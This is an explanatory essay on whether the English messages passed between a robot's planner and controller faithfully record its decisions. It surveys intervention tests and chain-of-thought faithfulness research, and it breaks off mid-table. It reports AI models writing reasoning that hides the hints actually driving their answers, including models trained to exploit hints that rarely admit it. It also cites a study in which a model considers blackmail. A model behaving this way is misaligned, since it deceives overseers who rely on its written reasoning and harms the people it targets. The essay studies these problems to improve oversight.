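# Are the natural-language messages inside robots faithful records of their decisions?

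## What do the parts of a language-model robot say to each other?

A language-model robot is a robot with at least one large neural network trained on text, or on text and images, in its software. Research groups began building these robots in earnest around 2022, and they now include table-top arms, wheeled household robots, drones and humanoids. Most have software divided into several parts. Typically one part turns sensor data into a description of the scene, another chooses what to do next, and another moves the motors. In many designs these parts exchange short passages of English, and the software can store every passage with a time stamp. An engineer who wants to know why a robot dropped a cup can then read these records. Whether they contain the actual reason depends on what each part does with the text it receives.

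### One task, three modules

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the dirty mug in the dishwasher. The robot's perception module turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of the scene, and later into reports of success or failure. Its planner, usually a large language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, chooses the next step and puts it into words. The controller turns that step and fresh sensor data into movements of the arm and gripper. In recent robots, the controller is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and text and produces robot movements, sometimes after writing text. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoids use one model for the plan and a VLA for the low-level commands.

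The three names refer to roles, and one program can fill more than one of them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, divides robot software into similar layers and allows one model to fill several roles or several models to share one role.

The log below is invented, but its messages are of the kinds that such robots produce.

| Line | Time (s) | From | To | Message |
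|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Perception module | Planner | A red mug and a blue mug are on the counter. The red mug has coffee in it. The dishwasher is open. |
| 2 | 1.1 | Planner | Its own notes | The red mug is dirty and the blue mug is clean, so the red mug goes in the dishwasher. |
| 3 | 1.3 | Planner | Controller | Pick up the red mug by the handle. |
| 4 | 6.0 | Perception module | Planner | The gripper is holding the red mug. |
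| 5 | 6.8 | Planner | Controller | Put the red mug on the top rack. |
| 6 | 11.5 | Perception module | Planner | The top rack is empty. The red mug is on the floor. |
| 7 | 12.6 | Planner | Its own notes | The mug slipped because the handle was wet. |
| 8 | 12.9 | Planner | Controller | Pick up the red mug from the floor. |

The eight lines of the log fit more than one history. In the most obvious one, the robot chose the right mug for a good reason, grasped it, lost it because the handle was wet, and went back for it. But the gripper may have closed on the rim, regardless of the instruction in line 3. The report in line 4 may be based on an image of a closed gripper near something red. Nothing in the log shows that any sensor detected water, so line 7 may be just a plausible explanation for the dropped mug.

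*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), uses a very similar case, in which a robot must find a cup, wash it and put it away. Its gripper closes without securing the cup. The survey treats this event as a record of the outcome, not of its cause. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Telling these causes apart requires evidence from the components involved.

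Only lines 3, 5 and 8 reach the controller. The reasons in lines 2 and 7 stay with the planner, so they can affect the motors only through the instructions that follow them.

### Numbers and sentences

Parts of robots exchanged messages long before any of those messages were in English. Early autonomous machines combined hand-built components for perception, planning and control, and components of this kind exchange mostly numerical data. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for connecting robot software, every message has a declared type that fixes its fields. A message giving a mug's pose would contain a time stamp, the name of a coordinate frame, three numbers for position and four for orientation. Gao and colleagues list other numerical information used for grasping a mug: a mask that marks which pixels belong to it, a cloud of three-dimensional points on its visible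 surface, the angles and velocities of the robot's joints, and readings from touch sensors.

Such messages are tedious to read but fairly easy to check. If the mug stood four centimetres from the reported position, someone can find the error with a ruler. English messages are easier to read but harder to check, because a sentence such as "the red mug is by the sink" has no units, coordinate frame or margin of error, and has a time only if the software adds one. Time matters because line 4 of the kitchen log may have been true at 6.0 seconds but false at 6.8, when the planner relied on it to issue its next instruction. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes that a robot's records separate what happened earlier, such as a successful grasp, from what is true now, such as whether the gripper still has the cup. It also proposes that the software around the model supply the missing details by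 storing when, where and in which coordinate frame the robot made each observation, and by attaching units to every command.

The receiving part also has a different job in the two kinds of system. In a simple conventional pick-and-place program, the part that moves the arm has no camera of its own. It moves the gripper to the pose in the message even if that pose is wrong, so the logged pose is the target the arm pursued. An English instruction leaves most of the movement unspecified, and the controller has to work it out from other information. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, gives the example "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how the arm should grip the handle.

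*Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for a two-armed robot that show roughly how much a sentence leaves out. The robot takes 16 numbers per time step, and its controller computes 50 steps in one batch, or 800 numbers, while line 3 of the kitchen log has eight words. Sa and colleagues also note that developers train and test all current VLAs only in English, though the underlying models could in principle accept other languages.

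### From Socratic Models to the robots of 2026

Three projects from 2022 set the pattern. Socratic Models joined pretrained networks through language, so that a model that couldn't process images could work from another model's description of a scene. A language model can propose sensible steps that the robot can't carry out, so SayCan weighed the model's suggestions against estimates of which learned skills would work in the current scene. Inner Monologue then fed scene descriptions, success signals and human comments back to the planner. Lines 1, 4 and 6 of the kitchen log are messages in the style of Inner Monologue.

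These early planners worked with separate, limited sets of movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a review by Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), identifies this as the weakness of the approach, since such robots generalise poorly beyond their predefined tasks. VLAs offered a way around this limit, because a controller that accepts free English can at least attempt an instruction that nobody had listed. The review credits RT-H, a Google model, with introducing hierarchy to VLAs. RT-H first predicts a phrase that its makers call a "language motion", then turns it into an action.

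Two 2025 systems developed the idea in different directions. Hi Robot used a VLM to choose the next step about once per second and a separate low-level controller to carry it out. In π0.5, one network writes a subtask and then produces the movements for it, so the sender and receiver of the message share the same learned parameters. The Hi Robot paper, as quoted in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, says that the separation of roles between models "is not fundamental to this design".

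Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) has more layers of English than either. A VLM that the company calls the orchestrator breaks the task into steps, checks whether each step has succeeded, and instructs a VLA in unrestricted natural language. The VLA can then write its own thoughts before it moves. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator consults the itinerary and the weather forecast, and issues the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and may then write an "inner monologue" of primitive motions such as "move the gripper to the left". Most of the text in the report's traces from the robot at work describes these primitive motions, including which arm moves forward, which wrist turns and by roughly how much.

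English instructions were still widely used in late 2026, alongside many other kinds of commands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind planner that hands motor execution to any VLA. A developer declares the VLA, or a navigation program, as a tool, and the planner calls it. The company's newest VLA, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), appeared on 10 November. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows a planner's written subtasks to clean rooms, make tea and collect laundry in episodes of up to 12 minutes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models with suitable surrounding software matched or beat task-specific controllers on many robot benchmarks. These models can call existing skills, send target positions straight to the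 robot's low-level control, or write a program that runs several actions before the model decides again. One robot may do all of these within a single task.

Other builders have dropped text between planner and controller. Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 system for humanoid robots, has a planner of 7 billion parameters that updates seven to nine times per second and a controller of 80 million parameters that issues commands 200 times per second. The planner sends the controller a single latent vector, a list of numbers that people cannot read directly. Figure trained the two parts together, which shaped the vector to suit the controller, not human readers. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 also passes a latent representation instead of text.

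| System | What passes from planner to controller | Form | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | A free English instruction, to which the controller may add English thoughts | Words | *Gemini Robotics 1.5* |
| τ0-VLA (2026) | An English subtask | Words | Cai and colleagues |
| π0.7 (2026) | An English subtask, generated pictures of the desired scene, labels for speed and quality | Words and images | Ai and colleagues |
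| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | A call to a VLA or a navigation program | Tool call | Hansen and Xu |
| General-purpose models as robot agents (2026) | A program, or a target for the gripper | Code or coordinates | *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* |
| Helix (2025) | One continuous vector | Latent vector | Figure |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | A latent representation | Latent vectors | *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* |

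For Helix and GR00T N1, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* concludes that the high-level decisions "cannot be read from the interface". An outsider would have to swap one vector for another and watch what changes. Systems that pass words are easier to inspect, since a person can at least see which instruction the planner issued.

Even there, the message passed between components may contain only a small part of what went into the choice. When the planner in τ0-VLA is uncertain, it generates several candidate subtasks. A second model predicts a picture of the scene that each would produce, and a third scores the pictures. A further model then writes the final subtask, which need not be any of the candidates, and the controller receives that one sentence. A log of the traffic between planner and controller would therefore omit the rejected options and their scores, unless the engineers also recorded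 the search.

### The two-level loop

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study, put the systems that work by written instruction into one formula. Let *I* be the task that the user sets, *oₜ* the robot's observation at time *t* (chiefly its camera images), *l* the planner's message and *a* an action of the motors. In slightly simplified notation, the planner draws a message from a probability distribution *P*, and the controller draws an action from a distribution *Q*:

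*l* ~ *P*( *l* | *o₁*, …, *oₜ*, *I* )

*a* ~ *Q*( *a* | *oₜ*, *l* )

The robot takes an observation, converts it to text in some designs, and adds it to a memory of earlier observations. The planner reads the memory and the task and writes the instruction *l*. The controller then produces a series of actions as new observations arrive, while *l* stays the same, until a stopping rule returns control to the planner. That rule may be a fixed timer, a detector that checks whether the step has succeeded, or the planner's forecast of how long the step should take.

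A single sentence therefore has to cover a lot of movement. Line 3 of the kitchen log applies for five and a half seconds, from 1.3 to 6.8. Kawaharazuka and colleagues give a top rate of 50 commands per second for an earlier Physical Intelligence model. At that rate, the controller would send 275 commands while the camera images changed and the sentence stayed the same.

Putting the two levels together gives the probability that the robot performs action *a*:

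Σ over all *l* of *Q*( *a* | *oₜ*, *l* ) × *P*( *l* | *o₁*, …, *oₜ*, *I* )

*Q* depends on *oₜ* as well as *l* because the controller receives camera input along with the message. The camera input is a side channel, a route by which information reaches the action without passing through the message. If *Q* were the same for every *l*, the whole sum would reduce to *Q*( *a* | *oₜ* ), because the probabilities of the messages add up to one. The planner's text would then be epiphenomenal, meaning that it would accompany the arm's action without influencing it. The planner would still write sensible instructions, and the log would look no different. A controller without *oₜ* would depend entirely on the message and would reach for the mug without seeing it.

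Working robots lie somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the formula. A controller trained on thousands of kitchen scenes might pick up the nearest mug regardless of the instruction in line 3. If that mug happened to be red, the log would match the behaviour even though the instruction had no effect. But Ai and colleagues could coach π0.7 in words, step by step, through a task that was new to it, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. That would be hard to explain if the words didn't affect the arm's movements.

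Controllers also have side channels other than the camera. In π0.7 the controller's prompt contains the user's overall task as well as the current subtask, so the arm could in principle follow the overall task and ignore the subtask. Ai and colleagues also left out each component of the prompt at random during training so that the model would work with any subset, including those without the subtask. The controller in τ0-VLA receives several camera views, the state of the robot's joints and a line of text about the robot's body and control mode. The controller in Helix gets the same images and robot state as the planner, but more often.

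Something similar can happen one step earlier, between the perception module and the planner. Some of the planners that Hu and colleagues tested received a text description of the scene as well as the camera images. Such a planner may rely on either, but the log will contain only the description. A planner in the style of Socratic Models receives no images, so it can rely only on the text.

A robot would be of little use if it could not adjust its grasp to what its camera shows, and eight words could never replace that view. The side channel is a problem only for someone who wants to treat the eight words as the record of why the arm moved.

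### The claim that readable messages make a robot transparent

Many builders want to treat these messages as faithful records of a robot's decisions, or come close to it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* says that when the VLA's thoughts are displayed, "we can inspect its planned actions and predict its next steps", and that this transparency "enhances both human-robot trust and the safety of robot operations". Its experiments measured one benefit of the thoughts, better progress on multi-step tasks. For the gain in interpretability, it offers what it calls qualitative evidence. The claim about prediction is modest, since predicting the next movement from a text requires only that the two reliably go together. To learn from the text why the robot moved, we need the text to have helped cause the movement, or at least to report what did.

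Similar statements appear in very different areas of robotics. *Lightweight Structured Multimodal Reasoning for Clinical Scene Understanding in Robotics* (2025) describes software for assistance in places such as operating rooms, where a language-model agent alternates between written reasoning and calls to tools. The paper argues that making the reasoning visible "improves transparency and supports auditable interaction protocols". *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes Agent-Driver, a driving system whose planner gives reasons such as "Yielding because the pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", and credits these explanations with improving safety and interpretability. An audit relies on the text more heavily than trust or prediction does, because an auditor reads it after something has gone wrong and may use it to assign blame.

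AI safety researchers have made a similar argument about language-model agents that work purely in software. If a model has to do its difficult reasoning in written English before it acts, a person or a second model can search that writing for signs of a harmful plan, which they can't do as directly with the network's internal numbers. The argument holds only if the written reasoning is the reasoning that leads to the act, as its more careful proponents acknowledge.

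That condition is harder to meet for a robot in a kitchen than for a software agent on a computer. A software agent's final output is often text, such as a terminal command, so the log contains the exact characters that the machine executed. The robot's last sentence is line 8, "Pick up the red mug from the floor", and another neural network, with its own view of the floor, turns that sentence into movement.

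## What makes a message a faithful record, and how can that be tested?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the model's output. In line 2 of the kitchen log, the reason given for choosing the red mug is that it is dirty and the blue one is clean. Most readers would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful if the planner picked the red mug because it stood nearer the middle of the image and then wrote a sentence that suited the choice. Readers can judge only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge reads why a model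 expects a defendant to reoffend and mistakes the text for the model's reasoning.

A text can also be useful without being faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call written reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the robot arrived at its action. Google DeepMind found that Gemini Robotics 1.5 made better progress on multi-step tasks when it wrote down its thoughts. This is evidence that the thoughts are functional, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

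The amount that written reasoning improves a model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much its answers depend on that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured both in a language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, testing dependence by how often the answer changed when they cut the reasoning short. On LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it short changed the answer more often than on six of the other seven sets.

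### Four conditions

A robot's message has a sender and a receiver, so there are more places for it to go wrong than in an explanation attached to a single answer. Before anyone can treat a message as the record of why the robot acted, four conditions have to hold:

1. **Grounding.** What the message states about the scene is true of what the sensors recorded.
2. **Reason.** The message reflects why the sender made its choice.
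3. **Dependence.** The receiver's action depends on the message, and in the way that its meaning suggests.
4. **Completeness.** The message omits no decisive factor.

Each can fail while the others hold. The red mug may be dirty even though dirt played no part in the planner's choice. The planner may have chosen for the reason it wrote, while the arm went for whichever mug was nearer. Or line 2 may be true and part of the reason, but leave out that the user had asked a minute earlier to keep the blue mug for a second coffee.

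Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw similar lines for a language model that reads a prompt *P*, writes a chain of thought *C* and gives an answer *A*. They require three things:

- Sufficiency: *H*( *A* | *C* ) is low, meaning that someone who has read the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: *I*( *P* ; *A* | *C* ) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer for someone who has already read the reasoning.
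- Necessity: *A* depends causally on *C*.

They show that these, too, are logically independent, and that nobody can establish necessity from transcripts alone. Testing it requires changing *C* and watching *A*. None of the three conditions requires the text to be true of the world. For a robot, truth has to be a separate condition, since "the dishwasher is open" can determine everything the robot does next and still be false.

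Most messages between planner and controller are commands, which don't give reasons. "Pick up the red mug" can record what the planner decided. If the arm's movement depends on that message, the message also explains why the arm went to the red mug and not the blue one, but it doesn't explain why the planner chose the red mug.

### Replacing the message

Engineers can test dependence by experiment. They hold the observation *o* fixed, replace the message *m*, and compare the resulting probabilities of an action *a*:

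*P*( *a* | do(*m*), *o* )

The "do" notation comes from the mathematics of causal inference and marks a message that the experimenter set rather than one that the planner sent. A log contains only the messages that the planner sent in a given scene, and the experiment adds messages that the planner did not send.

In an invented example, an engineer restores the same counter with the same two mugs before every run. The arm takes the red mug in 95 of 100 runs when told to pick up the red one, and in 87 of 100 when told to pick up the blue one. Changing the message therefore changes how often the arm takes the red mug by only 8 percentage points. A reader of the original log would not see this, because the planner always asked for the red mug in this scene. The log agrees with the action 95% of the time, so the reader would wrongly conclude that the arm does as it is told.

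Even those 8 points are uncertain. With 100 runs for each message, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 16 points. If the two rates are exact, the instruction decided the outcome in between 8 and 13 of every 100 runs. In at least 82, the arm would have taken the red mug whichever one the message named. The experiment doesn't identify which runs were which, so someone investigating a single dropped mug can only estimate the probability that the instruction decided which mug the arm took.

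Real robot arms can behave much like the invented one. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on them, changing only the object named in the instruction and keeping both objects visible and within reach. The π0.5 model went for the originally named object in 80.8% of trials and for the newly named one in 10.8%.

Training explains much of this. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, split the controller's behaviour into two factors, where *l* is the instruction:

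*P*( *a* | *o*, *l* ) ∝ *P*( *a* | *o* ) × *P*( *l* | *a*, *o* )

The first factor is how likely an action is given the scene alone. The second is how well the instruction fits that action. If the robot's training data nearly always paired this counter with the red mug, the first factor heavily favours the red mug, and the second has to favour a different action very strongly to overcome it.

A short derivation in *APT* (2026) shows why training may never sharpen it. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the model has the image, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image:

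*I*( *a* ; *l* | *o* ) ≤ *H*( *l* | *o* )

If 95% of the training examples with this counter asked for the red mug and the rest asked for the blue one, the right-hand side is about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A model that ignores language then performs almost as well in training as one that uses it. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without showing it any instructions, and it succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions. When the instruction can be predicted from the scene, a high success rate or a log that matches the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the messages had any effect.

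The replacement test has to specify what counts as a response. In the mug example, 13 of the runs with "blue" didn't end with the red mug, but the arm may have taken the blue one in only six of them and fumbled in the rest. Only those six would suggest that the message worked through its meaning, and even they could be misleading. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes controllers in which the instruction selects a familiar trajectory without the model locating the named object in the image. Such an arm reaches for the place where the blue mug usually stood in training, so a careful experimenter moves the mug as well as changing the word.

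Whether replacing a message changes a robot's behavior can also depend on when the replacement is made. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) switched π0.5's instruction at different points in tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The model followed every switch made at the start. It followed 12 of 48 switches to a different object made after 20 control steps, and 1 of 48 made after 60. An engineer who replaced line 3 of the kitchen log might likewise find that it controlled the arm completely at 1.3 seconds but had no effect at 4 seconds.

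### What the other tests can miss

Replacement isn't always possible, but researchers have several other tests. Most come from work on language models that write a chain of thought before answering.

| Test | In the kitchen | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking consistency | Compare "pick up the red mug" with the mug that the arm took | Text and action may both follow from the same image |
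| Cutting the text short | Delete the end of the planner's notes, then ask for the next step | The planner may work out the missing part again without writing it |
| Inserting an error | Change "the red mug is dirty" to "the blue mug is dirty" | The planner may notice the error, or may react to the oddity of the text |
| Changing the input | Wash the red mug and see whether the choice and the stated reason both change | Decisive factors that nobody thought to vary |
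| Re-inserting the model's own text | Take the instruction out and put the same words back | Everything about the text, since this checks only the apparatus |

Consistency checks are the easiest to run, because they need only the log. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they overstate faithfulness. Its 12 language models first filled in an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist or a trace of a program's variables, and then gave a final decision that a fixed rule could compute from it. The researchers counted how often the decision matched the structure, then edited the structure and counted how often the decision matched both before and after the edit. On three of the four datasets, the second figure was lower by 18 to 23 percentage points on average. When predicting a program's output, the largest model fell from 74% to 16%, probably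 because it could work out the answer from the program without its own trace. Part of the general shortfall arose because applying the rule is itself difficult for a language model, and most of the problem disappeared when the models handed that step to an external tool.

When Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, fewer than 10% of answers changed on three sets of questions, but more than 60% changed on a set of algebra problems. An unchanged answer suggests that the model had already settled on it. They note that the written reasoning can still be accurate in such cases, because a reason written after a decision can be the right one.

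Tests that insert errors can make a message look more or less faithful than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model considers blackmailing someone. When they inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning, the decision hardly changed. When they reran the model from the same point until it produced such a sentence itself, the effect was much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail entirely. The model had often ignored or overwritten inserted text that didn't fit its own reasoning.

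Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found the opposite bias on simple lookup puzzles. Editing a step in the visible text switched the answer to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. Replacing only the network's internal activations at that step, with the text unchanged, did so in 76.9%. A model that rereads an altered transcript may therefore rely on it more than it relied on the original. The results may differ from the blackmail case because each puzzle has a single right answer that follows mechanically from the steps, while the blackmail decision leaves room to disregard a stray sentence. Short robot commands largely avoid the problem of unnatural text, since the planner might well have sent "pick up the blue mug" itself, but the planner's private notes are more like the blackmail case.

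The main way to test whether a stated reason is the real one is to change the input. Researchers usually add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its reasoning counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the finding that at least 80% of the reasoning fails this test. But when they replaced the failed reasoning with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one setting. So the reasoning had often helped to produce the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. When they sampled one model 16 times, the chance that at least one of its explanations would name the professor rose to nearly 90%. Extra samples made little difference for hints placed in metadata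 or formatting.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. The correction is fair if the question is whether the text has a causal role, and it is why dependence and completeness need separate conditions. It helps less when someone is reading a robot's log after an accident, because they have one log, not sixteen, and the decisive factor is missing from it whether the reasoning was incomplete or unfaithful.

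Every test that alters text also needs controls, because replacing a message may disturb the robot in ways unrelated to the words. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, therefore removed the written reasoning of three driving models and re-inserted it unchanged. The models' output stayed identical in all 24 experiments, so any later change came from the new words. Another control is a placebo edit, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, as in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026). For the arm, this might be "grab the mug that is red". If the arm responds as strongly to the placebo as to "blue", it is sensitive to wording rather than meaning. The reverse check is to scramble the words, which keeps them but disrupts their meaning. One of the driving models reacted to scrambled reasoning about as much as to the original.

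### Signalling without listening

Researchers who train software agents to develop their own signals met these problems before anyone put language models into robots. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues introduced two terms for them in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. A log can demonstrate positive signalling but not positive listening.

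Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can come to predict its own next action even when they cannot influence the other agent. In their experiment, two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action, with a new random table of payoffs in every round. One agent's messages came to predict its next action. The researchers then trained new pairs, replacing every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The statistical link between the original messages and the sender's actions was about as strong, scoring 0.198 in the smallest games, compared with 0.202 when the messages were left intact.

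This happened because each agent used the same internal features to choose its action and its message. Features that distinguished actions therefore distinguished messages too, even when the message part was untrained. When agents used separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same thing can happen wherever actions and messages share features, as they do in some robot models, such as π0.5. The subtasks these models write match their movements, but we would expect that whether the text guides the arm or both merely come from the same features.

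Lowe and colleagues proposed measuring listening by the causal influence of communication, which is the mutual information between message and action when the experimenter sets the message and holds the situation fixed. For the invented arm, with "red" and "blue" equally likely, this is about 0.015 bits. An arm that always took the named mug would score 1 bit.

They also warn against testing messages by deleting them all and seeing whether performance drops. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so an empty message may disrupt a network that made no use of the content. Removing the channel before training is no better, because the extra network capacity that comes with a channel can help an agent learn even if it never uses the channel to communicate, as the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains. Jiang and colleagues similarly found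 that changing a robot's instruction could hurt its performance but rarely changed which object it went for. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success on one set of LIBERO tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. On the same set, naming a different object in the scene redirected the arm in only 13% of trials.

### Must the text carry everything?

Foutter and colleagues give the strictest definition of a faithful robot model. Their driving model receives an observation *o*, writes a description of the scene *z₁*, a justification *z₂* and a manoeuvre *z₃*, and then produces a path *a* for the car. In an ordinary model of this kind, every stage can also draw on *o* directly. In a faithful one, they propose, each stage depends only on the one before it:

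*π*( *a*, *z* | *o* ) = *p*( *z₁* | *o* ) × *p*( *z₂* | *z₁* ) × *p*( *z₃* | *z₂* ) × *p*( *a* | *z₃* )

All influence from the observation to the action then passes through the text. They call a model mechanistically faithful if it also behaves this way under intervention. For the last written step, the definition reduces to

*p*( *a* | do(*z₃* = *z′*), *o*, *z₁*, *z₂* ) = *p*( *a* | *z′* )

If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera must have no way to restore the original path.

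Checking this requires interventions at every step, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical during training. They instead test behavioural faithfulness, which a judge can assess from the recorded text and actions. The judge checks five pairs for consistency: observation and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. The record passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

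They prove that, given a perfect judge, passing the check is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness. If each stage comes only from the one before, a contradiction between two stages means that something else influenced the later one. A car that brakes after writing "the road is clear, continue" must have braked because of something other than that text. The proof also assumes that each stage follows from the meaning of the previous one. A network that had learned to turn left whenever it wrote "turn right" would fail the check even though the text carried all the influence, which is the correct result for anyone who wants to read the log.

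A consistency check can expose an unfaithful record, but Foutter and colleagues stress that passing one isn't enough to show that a record is faithful. If the planner always names the nearest mug, an arm that takes the nearest mug regardless of its instructions will pass every check.

Taken literally, the strict condition is unreasonable for a controller that must watch the scene, because the last factor, *p*( *a* | *z₃* ), contains no observation. The kitchen arm would have to grasp the mug without seeing it. Jacovi and Goldberg object more generally to such standards, arguing that any readable explanation is an approximation and loses information. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" that will probably never be found, and suggest that researchers instead measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and inputs.

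A more workable condition would apply only to what the message specifies. Let *g* be the choice that the message names, such as which mug to take. The details of the reach and grip can still depend on the camera image. The requirement is then *I*( *o* ; *g* | *m* ) ≈ 0, which means that once we know the message, the image should add almost no information about which mug the arm will go for.

Experiments can separate aspects of an action in this way. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports tests of six controllers on one layout of objects. Five completed the designated task in 92 to 96% of runs when given its instruction and in 2.5 to 9% without one, so the instruction largely determined which task they did. But all six started moving in every run with an empty instruction. A log of the instructions would therefore be a fair record of why a robot did one task rather than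 another, and a poor record of why it moved at all.

Sometimes even the weaker condition should not hold. If the message is false or out of date, we may want the controller to follow the camera instead, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a model's text firmly controls the car, errors in the text also affect the driving. A controller that can override its instructions is safer in such cases, but its log is a faithful record only if it also shows when the controller overrode them.

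The condition applies separately to each thing a message specifies. Line 3 of the kitchen log specifies a mug and a way of holding it. Swapping "red" for "blue" tests only the choice of mug. To find out whether "by the handle" affected the grip, the engineer has to change those words too, because the arm may well follow one part of the sentence and ignore the other.

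## Does a planner's stated reason match why it chose the plan?

Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments on whether the reasons language models write are the ones behind their answers. The planner's remark about the dirty mug in line 2 of the kitchen log is one such written reason. Almost all the experiments use written questions instead of robots. They show how a planner's stated reason can be wrong, but their percentages apply only to the models and questions tested.

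### Hidden cues and inserted mistakes

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023. They took reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard collection and added a cue to the prompt that favoured one answer. The cue was either an opinion credited to an authority or a pattern in the worked examples, such as the right answer always being option A. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically changed the models' answers but were never mentioned in the chains of thought.

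A kitchen planner could do the same. Line 1 of the log lists the red mug before the blue one. If the planner tends to choose the first object on a list, it may choose the red mug for that reason and then give dirt as the reason in line 2. Nobody would suspect this from reading line 2, but an engineer could test for it by swapping the order of the mugs in line 1.

Lanham and colleagues changed the model's written reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut it short in some tests, and in others they had another model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, which gives 6%, and the model then chose 4.67% from the list of options. On a scale where 0 means the mistakes never changed an answer, algebra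 problems like this one scored 0.52 and easy school science questions scored 0.07.

The model seems to have relied on its written steps mainly for questions it couldn't answer without them, and larger models could answer without them more often. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing out the reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, the answers depended less on the written steps when the sums were easier. A more capable planner may therefore write reasons that have less to do with its choices, at least on the same household tasks.

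### Hints in newer models

By 2025, developers were training "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When further training by trial and reward led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

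Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Model size made little difference. This doesn't contradict Lanham and colleagues, who measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning text, while Young measured what the text disclosed.

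DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the standard for an acknowledgement was probably looser. Young's own data show that the standard matters a great deal. One method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table gives both results and adds possible kitchen counterparts.

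| Hint | Possible counterpart in the kitchen | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, telltale words first |
|---|---|---|---|
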